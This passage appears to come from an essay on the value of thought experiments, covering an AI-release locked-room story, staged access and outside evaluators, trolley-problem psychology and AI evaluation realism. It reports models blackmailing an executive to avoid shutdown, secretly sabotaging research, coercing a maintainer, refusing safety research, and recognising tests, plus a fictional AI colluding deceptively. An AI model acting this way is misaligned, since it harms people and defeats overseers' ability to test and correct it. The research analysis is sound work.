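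The authority has a two-person rule for the device that would destroy DELPHI. If the two people disagree, DELPHI keeps running, whereas a two-person rule for letting an AI out would keep it inside. Long can therefore block DELPHI's destruction by himself, and only a rule about visits keeps him from being alone with it.

Another safeguard is to ask both AIs the same question, without letting them communicate, and to treat similar answers as a sign of honesty. DELPHI compares this to two people who lose touch while arranging to meet in New York and both go to Grand Central Station at noon because it is the obvious choice, which economists call a Schelling point. But two dishonest AIs could also settle on the same obvious deception without communicating. DELPHI and Long coordinate this way when Long smuggles in a USB stick before DELPHI has mentioned the port.

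Darnton says he wanted to write an optimistic story about states cooperating, but the cooperation became more sinister as he wrote. The story is useful to anyone designing a two-person rule because it prompts them to ask what one person can do while the other is out of the room, but it is not evidence about real institutions.

### Access in stages

In 2026, companies decided who could use their most capable models, and they often widened access gradually. Dataconomy (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to around 50 organisations, while OpenAI planned to distribute a cybersecurity model more broadly. OpenAI used several levels of verification, and higher levels unlocked more powerful features, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity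 model* that the company split Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, into two tiers in August.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore planned to offer Astra for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers first and later, through the Daybreak Blue tier, to people defending computer systems. It released the rest of the model faster. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations would get it first, followed within days by paying ChatGPT customers and developers.

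OpenAI could also pause training and resume it later. It paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It paused its largest run for longer and restarted it on 28 August under stricter requirements.

OpenAI's staged access mainly controls which people may use an AI's dangerous abilities, whereas the woman's key controls what the AI itself may do. Even a small group of honest testers could be using an AI that misbehaves on its own. OpenAI treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate dangers. It guards against unauthorised actions by training the model to respect restrictions and by using monitoring that can stop a task.

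Limits on access can also do harm. OpenAI released a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, in November, again starting with a limited number of customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed.

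### Evaluators without a key

A company that sets every tier of access itself still has sole control, even if many of its employees share the decision. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged that his company would do the same.

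Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR, the evaluator Amodei named, is not a meaningful check because it has close social ties to people at AI companies, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team has begun to receive this access and will publish its risk assessments. Publication answers part of the objection, because a company would find it awkward to ignore a damning report, but METR still couldn't stop a release.

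OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

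Such evaluators resemble a colleague who can watch the woman's conversation, read the AI's records and report her findings to people outside, but has no key. The colleague's position is still much better than the woman's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on a company's procedures, which nobody can inspect by questioning the model.

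### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much these differences can matter. Suppose releasing the AI is worth +100 if it is trustworthy and −1,000 if it isn't, while keeping it locked up is worth 0. The chance that it is trustworthy is 0.8. To score an option, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. Release scores

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−1,000) = 80 − 200 = −120.

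So the door should stay shut, even though the AI is probably trustworthy. If *p* is the chance that it is trustworthy, release scores above 0 only when 100*p* > 1,000(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 10/11, or about 0.91.

A third option, limited access, would be worth +20 if the AI is trustworthy and −30 if it isn't. Its expected value is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = +10, which is higher than that of either release or the locked door. The AI is still 80% likely to be trustworthy, so the locked door came out best before only because there was no third option.

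The figure of −30 holds only if the limits work. If an untrustworthy AI had more than about a 5 per cent chance of turning limited access into full freedom, with the full loss of 1,000, limited access would score below 0. After the failures of isolation in 2026, it isn't safe to assume that the chance is below 5 per cent.

The next version of the example adds a test that 95 per cent of trustworthy AIs and 20 per cent of untrustworthy ones pass. Among 100 AIs, 76 of the 80 trustworthy ones pass, and so do four of the 20 untrustworthy ones. So 76 of the 80 that pass are trustworthy, and a passing AI has a 0.95 chance of being trustworthy, up from 0.8. Releasing it scores 95 − 50 = +45 and becomes the best option. An AI that fails the test should stay locked up.

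| Situation | Chance of trustworthiness | Release | Limited access | Keep locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.80 | −120 | +10 | 0 |
| Passed the test | 0.95 | +45 | +17.5 | 0 |
| Failed the test | 0.20 | −780 | −20 | 0 |
| Passed a test that untrustworthy AIs pass equally often | 0.80 | −120 | +10 | 0 |

The last row describes a test that 95 per cent of untrustworthy AIs also pass. The chance stays at 0.8 whether the AI passes or fails, so the guards learn nothing. The woman has the same problem with conversation, because both kinds of AI say the same reassuring things. Laboratories can have it too. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks with decoy systems nearby, to see whether they would attack the decoys instead of doing the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but an untrustworthy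 AI that recognised the decoys would also have left them alone. Apollo Research lists such evaluation awareness among the limits of testing a finished model.

The test's value also depends on how bad the disaster would be. If releasing an untrustworthy AI were worth −2,000, release would score −5 even if the AI passed the test, while limited access would still score +17.5. Someone who thinks the disaster would be far worse than that can reasonably decide that passing this test doesn't justify full release and still favour a trial period, provided they trust the limits.

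So far, keeping the AI locked up has scored 0, which assumes that the woman alone controls access to it. In the original choice between release and the locked door, an untrustworthy AI might instead have a chance *q* of causing the full harm even if she keeps it locked up, because it could get out another way or another laboratory could release a copy. Keeping it locked up then scores 0.2 × *q* × (−1,000), or −200*q*. Release still scores −120, so it is the better option only if *q* is above 0.6. With these numbers, even a 50% chance that an untrustworthy AI would cause the harm anyway doesn't justify release.

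The number of keyholders does not by itself affect any of these scores. Twelve people with the same evidence and the same two options would also get −120 for release. The recommendation to keep advanced AI sealed depends on the premise of a single keyholder, mainly because she has no staff to supervise limited access and no time to run tests. It also depends on the premise that she comes from the present, because she doesn't know which tests work.

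### When the choice really is forced

The story's defenders can reply that some decisions are irreversible. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can copy them and the company can't get the copies back. Staged access can postpone such a decision but can't make it reversible. Even after the AI in the example passes its test, there is a 5 per cent chance that it is untrustworthy, and somebody has to accept or refuse that risk.

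The people who make these decisions may also be few and hard for others to check. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said the company had carried out its "standard testing process" with the government before releasing Astra. He declined to explain the process, so outsiders couldn't tell from his account whether the government could have stopped the release.

Safeguards can fail and leave one person to decide alone, as happens to Professor Long. In an emergency, people might die while that person waits for a colleague, and the only options left might be to open the door or keep it shut. The two-option calculation is then the right one to use, and a story that removes every other option is good practice for making that decision.

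This is a good reason to think about forced choices, but not to assume that laboratories face one now. The woman's story begins when she is already in the room, whereas engineers who see an irreversible decision coming may still have months to add a second key, improve their tests or arrange a trial period. Anyone who uses the story to advise them has to show that they no longer have that time.

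## Whether readers accept the premises they are given

Readers may not accept a thought experiment's premises, even when the author limits the choice to two options. Someone who reads that the woman must either open the door or keep it shut may still assume that help will arrive if she waits. Conceivabilists need readers to judge the case as written, because a verdict on a different case can't refute the principle under test. Many realists about cases doubt that readers can do this. Psychologists have tested whether they can, mostly with trolley problems.

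### Doubts about stated outcomes

Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues (2018), in *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, ran seven studies with 968 participants in all. They told participants explicitly that an action would have a particular result, but participants still relied on their own estimates of how likely that result was, which influenced their moral judgements. This is awkward for moral psychology because people who approve of one killing more than another may be responding to a moral difference, such as whether the killer intends the death, or may simply think the first killing is more likely to work.

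*Decisions in moral dilemmas* (Shou and Song, 2017) compared two stories. In the first, you are driving a truck near a cliff when a car with five people in it stops in front of you. You can knock the car over the edge or swerve into a passer-by. In the second, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless you push an innocent man off a cliff. The truck story resembles the ordinary trolley problem, while the hostage story is closer to the footbridge version, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man in front of it.

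Of the 57 people who read the truck story, 47 thought killing one person was morally better than letting five die. Only 26 of the 55 who read the hostage story agreed. Both groups then estimated how likely each outcome was, and those who read the truck story were more confident that the people they meant to save would survive.

Shou and Song ran a second experiment, with 401 people, to check whether people had adjusted their estimates to justify the choice they had just made. They gave some participants a third option that would save everyone. About nine in ten of them took it and so had no killing to justify, but their estimates were much the same as everyone else's. This time the instructions said outright that the five "will not die" if you kill the one. Even so, the regression results imply that people on average gave the five a 74 per cent chance of surviving if you swerved the truck,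 and only a 40 per cent chance if you pushed the man.

The hostage story could happen, so someone who insists on realistic thought experiments could accept it. Readers presumably doubted it because they don't expect gangsters to keep promises. A realistic story can therefore have a premise that readers don't believe.

Readers may doubt a stated outcome partly because of the word "will". People often use it for what they expect rather than what they are sure of, as in "the battery will last an hour and a half". In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020) asked 84 people about 18 dilemmas worded with "will". Only about 14 per cent of the answers gave the five people a 100 per cent chance of survival if the one person was killed.

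In the second study by Shou and colleagues, 138 people read dilemmas worded with "will" and 134 read versions that gave each outcome a "100% chance". Approval of the killing was higher with the second wording, rising from 78 to 82 per cent in the ordinary trolley problem, from 35.5 to 43 per cent in the footbridge version, and from 71 to 81 per cent in a story about an overloaded lifeboat. Shou and colleagues note that seeing a number may also prompt people to think more analytically, so greater belief in the outcomes may not fully explain the difference.

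In 2014, Katherine Kortenkamp and Colleen Moore told some people only that the outcomes of a dilemma "might" happen. These people were less likely to call killing one to save five appropriate or moral than those told the outcomes would happen. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, lists three possible reasons: people may discount a benefit that might not come, fall back on rules when they are unsure, or worry more about losses. The experiment shows that stated uncertainty affects people's judgments, but it doesn't by itself show that people doubt outcomes described as certain.

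Few people say openly that they can't accept a story. Nautilus' *It's Time to Retire the "Trolley Problem"* (2016) describes a 2009 paper in which about 5 per cent of the subjects in one study and 12 per cent in another circled a statement that they couldn't take the description seriously. Joshua Greene and his colleagues probably wrote that paper, since Bostyn (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, credits their 2009 paper with measuring how far subjects could suspend disbelief. Greene's group also found that people who expected an action to turn out worse in real life approved of it less, and called this "unconscious realism". An experimenter who excluded only the people who said they couldn't accept the story would still include many who had assumed different odds without saying so.

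### When a refusal is only arithmetic

If killing one person saves five others with probability *p*, and the five will certainly die otherwise, the expected gain is 5*p* − 1 lives. That is four lives if the plan is certain to work, 1.5 if *p* is 0.5, and −0.5 if *p* is 0.1, in which case the killing would do more harm than good on average. A reader who privately puts *p* below 0.2 and cares only about the number of lives should refuse. An experimenter who assumes this reader believed the plan was certain to work will wrongly conclude that the reader holds a rule against killing.

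Readers may also doubt that the five will die if nobody acts. Nautilus quotes the psychologist Christopher Bauman and his colleagues as saying that people often ask whether the workers on the track really have nowhere to go. If the five have a chance *q* of surviving anyway, the expected gain is 5(*p* − *q*) − 1. A reader who puts *p* at 0.7 and *q* at 0.55 gets −0.25, so they refuse even though they think the plan would probably work.

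It is hard to say how many refusals this explains. On average, people in Shou and colleagues' first study gave the five in the footbridge case a 68.5 per cent chance of surviving if the man was pushed and a 25.5 per cent chance if he wasn't. On those figures, pushing him would save a net 1.15 lives or so, but only 24 per cent chose to push. Some people may have been more sceptical than the average suggests, because 50 per cent was a common answer, and anyone who gave it for both chances would expect pushing to save nobody. But in the second study, where the outcomes had a "100% chance", 57 per cent still refused. Either they didn't believe that figure or they had another reason not to push.

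In Shou and Song's hostage story the arithmetic is much closer. They report that killing had the higher expected value for almost everyone, including people who refused, and infer that beliefs about the odds can't fully explain the refusals. But the formula they print subtracts the victim's chance of survival from the value of killing him, when a count of lives should add it. Counting survivors directly from the averages implied by their regression gives:

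- if you push the man: 5 × 0.40 + 0.14 = 2.14 expected survivors
- if you don't: 5 × 0.32 + 0.40 = 2.00 expected survivors

A typical reader of that story therefore had almost no reason to push based on the number of lives saved, so a refusal is weak evidence that they hold a rule against killing.

The threshold of 0.2 also holds only if people treat a certain death and a one-in-five chance of five deaths as equally bad, and many don't. In Shou and Song's *Moral Reasoning as Probability Reasoning* (2015), most people who had first chosen to kill the one changed their minds as soon as the deaths of the five were less than certain. Yeo's *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences* found that people differ considerably in how they weigh such risks. For someone who strongly dislikes causing a certain death, even a small private doubt could reverse the verdict.

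Other experiments show that people do more than count lives. In *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* (2021), Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues described Harry, who can save two people by raising each of four bystanders' risk of death by 25 percentage points. This adds one expected death, whatever the starting risk. On a scale from −5 to 5, people's average confidence that Harry should act was 1.55 when the risk rose from 0 to 25 per cent, and −0.55 when it rose from 75 to 100 per cent.

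Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues report in *Trolley Problems Reimagined* that people were about evenly split on killing one person to save two, but mostly opposed killing 99 to save 100, although each plan saves one life overall. They think many people believe that rights can be overridden, but only for a large enough benefit. A reader who believes this does have a rule against killing, but private doubts about the premises still matter, because they can make the benefit seem too small to override the rule.

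### Error or sensible refusal

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt used a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who decide to sleep together once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say the pair did wrong. Many mention the danger of having a disabled child or the emotional damage, and when an interviewer reminds them that the story rules these out, they often give up the reason but still say it was wrong. Haidt took this as a sign that people judge first and look for reasons afterwards.

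Another explanation is that people doubt that nobody was hurt. They may think that siblings who did this would come to regret it, even in a story where they don't. A third is that people accept the happy ending but still blame Julie and Mark for taking the risk. The two couldn't have known that it would bring them closer, so they were lucky, like Walsh's drunk driver. On this explanation, people who mention emotional damage understood the story, but they may be judging the decision while the interviewer is asking about the outcome.

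The same ambiguity affects the footbridge case. An author can stipulate that the man's body will stop the trolley, but a person on the bridge couldn't know this. A reader can therefore believe that the push would work and still think that anyone who tried it would be reckless. Nelkin and colleagues avoid this problem by saying that Harry "knows" his plan will certainly work. Readers then have to imagine him having knowledge that hardly anyone ever has, but the question is clear.

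Some failures to accept a premise are clearly errors. "Salmon can fly" follows from "All fish can fly" and "Salmon are fish", and a person who says it doesn't because salmon can't fly has answered the wrong question. Shou and Song compare their results to experiments from the 1950s in which people judged whether a conclusion was believable instead of whether it followed. If a question is about a principle, answering "but the push wouldn't work" is the same kind of mistake.

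Readers' doubts can be well reasoned, however. In *The Effect of Probability Anchors on Moral Decision Making*, Brand and Oaksford gave 225 people hints about the odds without stating them. In a story about poisonous fumes in a hospital, they varied how many minutes the fumes had been leaking. The hints changed verdicts in every dilemma except the trolley problem, where the hint was the length of an old, frayed wire that carried the signal to the switch. In a second experiment, Brand and Oaksford stated the probabilities outright, and verdicts on the trolley problem changed too. They suggest that the first group hadn't believed the length of the wire would make much difference. If so, readers were checking whether the mechanism made sense.

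A conceivabilist could reply that all these experiments tested ordinary people, and that philosophers are better at setting their beliefs aside. Shou and colleagues think so too, but they recruited their participants online and didn't test philosophers. Even if they are right, an author who appeals to what "most people would say" still needs most people to have judged the case as described.

The evidence doesn't show that realists about cases are right either. People accept premises in part, because otherwise stating a probability wouldn't have changed their verdicts. Zlobina, of Novosibirsk State University, reports that how realistic or plausible people found a set of dilemmas had no significant relation to how often they chose the better outcome. This need not conflict with the other results, since a reader can find a runaway trolley absurd and still accept that the switch works, or find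 the hostage story realistic and still distrust the gangster. Asking readers about the particular premise is therefore more useful than asking how realistic the whole story is.

### Doubts about the locked room

Readers of the locked-room story may not believe that the room is sealed, and the failures of isolation in 2026 could give them good reason not to. A reader who expects the AI to get out anyway may say that the woman should open the door and hope it is grateful. An author who assumes that readers believed the room was sealed could mistake this answer for sympathy with the imprisoned AI.

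Doubting that an AI is harmless has the opposite effect. To test the claim that it is wrong to keep a thinking being locked up, an author might stipulate that the AI is harmless. Suppose a reader privately believes there is still a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous. With the values from the earlier worked example, release then scores 90 − 100 = −10, so the reader decides against it. This reader may agree that a harmless AI should be released, but the author will count them as someone who thinks an AI has no claim to freedom.

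Readers may also doubt that the woman has only the AI's words to go on, because people who talk face to face usually notice a hesitation or a nervous look. A reader who imagines the AI with a voice that might falter gives her evidence the author meant to exclude. The author could help readers accept the premise by saying that the AI communicates only in text and can take any amount of time over each reply.

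Authors can also ask readers what they believed. After giving a verdict, readers could estimate how likely the AI is to escape if the door stays shut, and how likely it is to do harm if the woman lets it out. If the readers who wanted the door shut also thought the AI was dangerous, the author would have to make it more believable that the AI is harmless before drawing any conclusion about captivity.

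The same questions would help in an experiment on realism. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, moved a trolley problem into a more familiar setting with the same structure. In the standard version, people's verdicts had depended on the role of the person who acts, and this effect reversed in the familiar setting. For the locked room, half the readers could get the version with the woman from the past, and the other half a version with a night guard at a present-day laboratory, with the same conversation and two options. If the two groups gave different verdicts, their estimates would help to show whether they disagreed about captivity or had only imagined different risks.

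## Whether lessons from invented scenarios hold for real AI systems

A reader who accepts every premise of a thought experiment can still reach a verdict that fits the story but is wrong in the real world. People can partly check for this in two kinds of AI scenario. Researchers have put self-driving cars into trolley problems, and AI companies put their own models into invented situations to see how they behave.

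### Trolley problems for self-driving cars

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes an online game about self-driving cars that can't avoid a fatal accident. In one accident, the brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside. Players click on the outcome they prefer for each of the thirteen accidents in a session. The accidents vary in nine factors, including how many people die, how old they are and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The game collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

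Because so many people played, Awad and colleagues could estimate how much each factor mattered, averaged over all the others. Players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one. They also strongly preferred saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, and they had a weaker preference for executives over homeless people. A German ethics commission had proposed in 2017 that cars never distinguish between people by age. Awad and colleagues expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child, though they don't say that governments must follow public opinion.

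The Moral Machine's players were volunteers, so they aren't representative samples of their countries. Awad and colleagues defend the game's external validity by pointing out that its results match other data. For example, the more a country's culture differs from that of the United States in the World Values Survey, the more its players' choices differ from those of American players, with a correlation of 0.49. This suggests that the choices reflect real moral attitudes. It doesn't show whether judgments about scenarios in which deaths are certain make good rules for traffic, which someone programming a car needs to know.

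In 2016, the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued that lessons from the trolley problem don't hold for self-driving cars. The person at the trolley switch decides alone and in seconds, while manufacturers, regulators and others settle a car's behaviour in advance, for many situations at once. The trolley problem also sets aside moral and legal responsibility, which a company that sells cars can't do. Finally, the person at the switch knows what each choice will do, but a car's software has to rely on estimates of what will happen.

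The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that the important questions arise in ordinary driving, such as how a car should approach a crossing when its view of the pavement is poor. Every car with the same software makes the same choice, so a small decision about speed affects the whole fleet. If a fleet approached such crossings ten million times a year, with a one in a million chance of killing someone each time, slowing down enough to halve that chance would save five lives a year. If the same fleet faced one real dilemma a year, between hitting one person and hitting two, the best possible rule for dilemmas would save one life a year.

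Awad and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that the right guideline for a dilemma doesn't depend on how often dilemmas occur. That is true if the car always knows when it is in one, but if it can detect dilemmas that aren't there, their rarity can affect which rule is best. Suppose a fleet meets one real dilemma every billion kilometres, and its sensors wrongly detect one every hundred million. The cars would then apply the rule by mistake ten times for each time it was needed, and a rule that makes a car swerve could kill more people than it saves.

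Geoff Keeling defended trolley problems in 2020 on the grounds that they isolate questions of value. A self-driving car overtaking a cyclist can pass close, which endangers the cyclist, or swing wide, which endangers an oncoming driver. Its designers need to know how likely each collision is and how much each harm matters. Because the outcomes in a trolley problem are certain, designers can use one to consider the second question by itself. On this view, they don't have to program the car to follow the verdict they reach in the trolley problem.

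This is a good defence as long as people weigh certain and possible harms the same way, but the experiments on readers' private probabilities suggest that they often don't. A preference for sparing children, measured with certain deaths, may therefore be stronger or weaker than it would be for a one in a million risk. Designers could still learn from it that they face a question they would otherwise have settled without noticing, for example by writing software that brakes later for people it has trouble detecting.

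### Imagined mice and real mice

People may also act differently from how they say they would. Bostyn tested this with 192 students at Ghent University. In a laboratory, each student saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. After 20 seconds, a very painful but non-lethal shock would go to the five, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the one. In fact, no mouse got a shock. Another 83 students only read a description and said what they would do.

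34 per cent of the students who imagined the mice said they would leave the five to be shocked, but 16 per cent of those who faced real mice did so. The hypothetical question therefore made people seem about twice as reluctant to redirect the harm as they were.

The students had also all answered ten standard dilemmas about people. Those who were more willing to sacrifice one person in these dilemmas were more likely to say they would press the button for the imaginary mice, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (1 would mean no connection). For the real mice, the odds ratio was 1.35, which wasn't statistically significant. Bostyn concludes that hypothetical dilemmas do little to predict behaviour, although the students' answers did predict how much they doubted their real decision and how uncomfortable they felt about it.

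The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The reported statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the second odds ratio. That range includes both 1 and 2.14, so the dilemmas might predict real choices as well as they predict imaginary ones. The students also doubted the setup. On average they were 55.1 per cent sure that no shock would come, though only 12 were certain. Accounting for their scepticism didn't change the results.

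Bialek (2019) also rejects the view that hypothetical dilemmas tell us little about real decisions. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, point out that they had compared imagined and real trolley problems several years earlier, and that the new experiment had changed the victims to mice and the harm to electric shocks. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2019) reply that they had relied on three findings, including that people chose differently when the dilemma was real. That finding is more secure, and it is enough to show that answers to an imaginary case can wrongly predict how often people make a given choice in a real one.

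### An AI that blackmails an imaginary executive

Researchers can watch what an AI model does instead of asking what it would do, but the situation is usually still invented. *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in 2025, tested models from several companies as email assistants in a fictional business. In its best-known scenario, the AI learns from the emails that an executive is about to have it shut down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he left them running.

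In one version, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested before it acted. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of runs when it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent when it said it was a test. On the face of it, testers would greatly underestimate the danger if the model recognised the test.

That comparison doesn't show that believing the situation was real caused the blackmail. Anthropic didn't control what the model concluded in each run, so something else may have affected both the conclusion and the behaviour. For example, a model that was absorbed in its role might be more likely both to call the office real and to use blackmail to keep its place there.

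An experiment in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) comes closer to testing the cause. It used the same blackmail scenario with a smaller Qwen model that its developers had trained to accept facts stated in the prompt. Without added facts, the model committed blackmail in 13 of 120 runs. When the prompt said that the deployment was real, it did so in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 runs, depending on where the statement appeared. These differences could easily be due to chance.

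The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the Qwen model had called the scenario a test in only 5 of 120 runs to begin with, so the statement could do little to reduce suspicion. But it suggests that testers can't make an unrealistic scenario informative just by declaring it real. Similarly, in the experiments on human readers, people told that five victims "will not die" still doubted it.

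### The charge of contrivance

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare such studies to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers reported feats such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

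Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think some scenarios prompt bad behaviour from AI models in a similar way. Its designers acknowledged that the blackmail story ruled out other ways for the model to meet its goal and put it under strong pressure. If a model takes the only route left to it, we learn that it can behave harmfully. We learn much less about how inclined it is to do so without such pressure (its propensity) or how often it would do so in real use.

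They also suspect that a menacing story can make an ordinary result look alarming. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better, and it sometimes recommends one and sometimes the other. Nobody would call this a threat to humanity, yet they say many experiments in which a model wavers between completing a task and allowing itself to be shut down have the same structure.

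The dessert comparison is a useful control, but developers train models to treat blackmail very differently from a choice of desserts. If a model wavers just as readily when one of its options would ruin somebody's life, the training hasn't worked, and an experimenter needs the blackmail story to find that out. In the terms used for the locked room, the threat to the executive is an essential premise for a lesson about harm but not for one about conflicting instructions.

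Defenders of contrived tests can reply that a rare case may still show what a model can do. Like a conceivabilist's counterexample, one strange scenario in which a model reliably commits blackmail refutes the claim that its training has made it incapable of blackmail. Summerfield and colleagues accept that single cases can draw attention to a risk, but they want to know whether the behaviour can be repeated. A tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and we can't tell which from one call.

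They also say that a model that can scheme but isn't inclined to poses a lesser kind of risk, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is less reassuring if the person giving the instructions means harm. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail study, includes invented scenarios of this kind, in which models help a user commit fraud.

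The follow-up also mentions a real case of coercion. After the volunteer maintainer of a software library rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. This happened outside any test, so a researcher's script can't explain it. But like the invented blackmail, a single incident doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

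### From a test to a frequency

How often a model misbehaves in a certain kind of situation depends on the chance that the situation arises and the chance that the model misbehaves when it does. A test can estimate only the second. Suppose a model commits blackmail in half of all runs of a scenario, and people use it for a hundred million sessions a month. If a situation like the one in the test comes up once in ten million sessions, there will be about five cases of blackmail a month, but if it comes up once in ten billion, there will be one about every 17 years.

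Even the figure of one half may not carry over, since researchers often adjust a scenario until something interesting happens. Lynch and colleagues say they deliberately searched for failures and often tailored the details to the models they were testing. A low rate for another model may only mean they hadn't found the version that would make it fail. In one scenario, they ran each of twelve models 20 times to see whether it would secretly sabotage a research project. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 11 times, one other model did so once, and the other ten never did.

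Twenty runs can show that a behaviour recurs but cannot rule it out. For a model with no sabotage in 20 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval that Lynch and colleagues use extends from 0 to about 16 per cent. Even if the invented situation matched real ones perfectly, that result would be compatible with anything from no sabotage to about 160 cases in a thousand similar situations in real use.

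### Models that recognise a test

It is hard to make an invented scenario exactly like real use, and models increasingly notice the difference. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or says, that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of cases in which a model talked about being evaluated rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. These figures include only cases in which the model mentioned being evaluated, so it may have recognised more of the tests.

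*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a model's behaviour might depend on signs of a test. The dependence may be incidental, if the model has merely picked up habits that fit the style of test questions, or strategic, if the model pursues different aims depending on whether it seems to be in a test. Both kinds of model behave identically within the tests.

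Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro said that it might be in an evaluation. It committed secret sabotage in seven of those runs and in four of the other eight. The numbers are too small to show a difference between the two groups, but they are very different from the figures for Claude Opus 4. Models can also mistake reality for a test. In 2026, Claude models attacked real organisations' systems in what they took to be an exercise.

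Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, note that a test can be revealed by its environment, such as a simulated computer that returns implausible files, or by its task, because a model may rarely get a chance to sabotage safety research except in a test. To separate the two, they took ordinary programming tasks that their colleagues had actually given to an AI assistant and ran them in their simulation. When asked which record came from a test, most models did no better than guessing, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time.

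The models could still recognise the scenarios that offered an opportunity for sabotage, often because the stakes were so high. Improving the simulated computer can't remove that clue. Souly and colleagues argue that this may not matter when models get the same tasks in real use, since they would then be just as suspicious there as in the test. The argument fails for tasks that models don't yet get in real use, including many of the dangerous ones.

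Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in any of the four models they tested. They warn that a model might commit sabotage only when it was very confident of not being caught, so the result is limited evidence of safety. Another of their findings did carry over to real use. In the simulations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that they found objectionable. Sonnet 4.5 also refused a real request from the researchers to help format the text of their scenarios, saying it didn't want to assist with research involving deception. Two such refusals outside the tests are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the simulation alone didn't produce the behaviour.

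### What happens when tests become more realistic

Many of these tests use Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model plays the users and the computer system that another model deals with. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) made Petri's scenarios more realistic by having a copy of the tested model criticise each step before it was used. They then showed the tested model a record of a test next to a record of real use and asked it to pick the more realistic one. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the test about half the time.

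| Model tested | Test judged more realistic, before | After | Worrying behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

All four models could still usually pick out the test. Ahlqvist and colleagues also repeated 50 real programming tasks in simulation, much as Souly and colleagues had, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 judged even the best simulations more realistic than the real tasks less than 20 per cent of the time. Both are newer than the models that could only guess. The methods differ, but the comparison suggests that models may be getting better at recognising tests as fast as researchers improve the tests.

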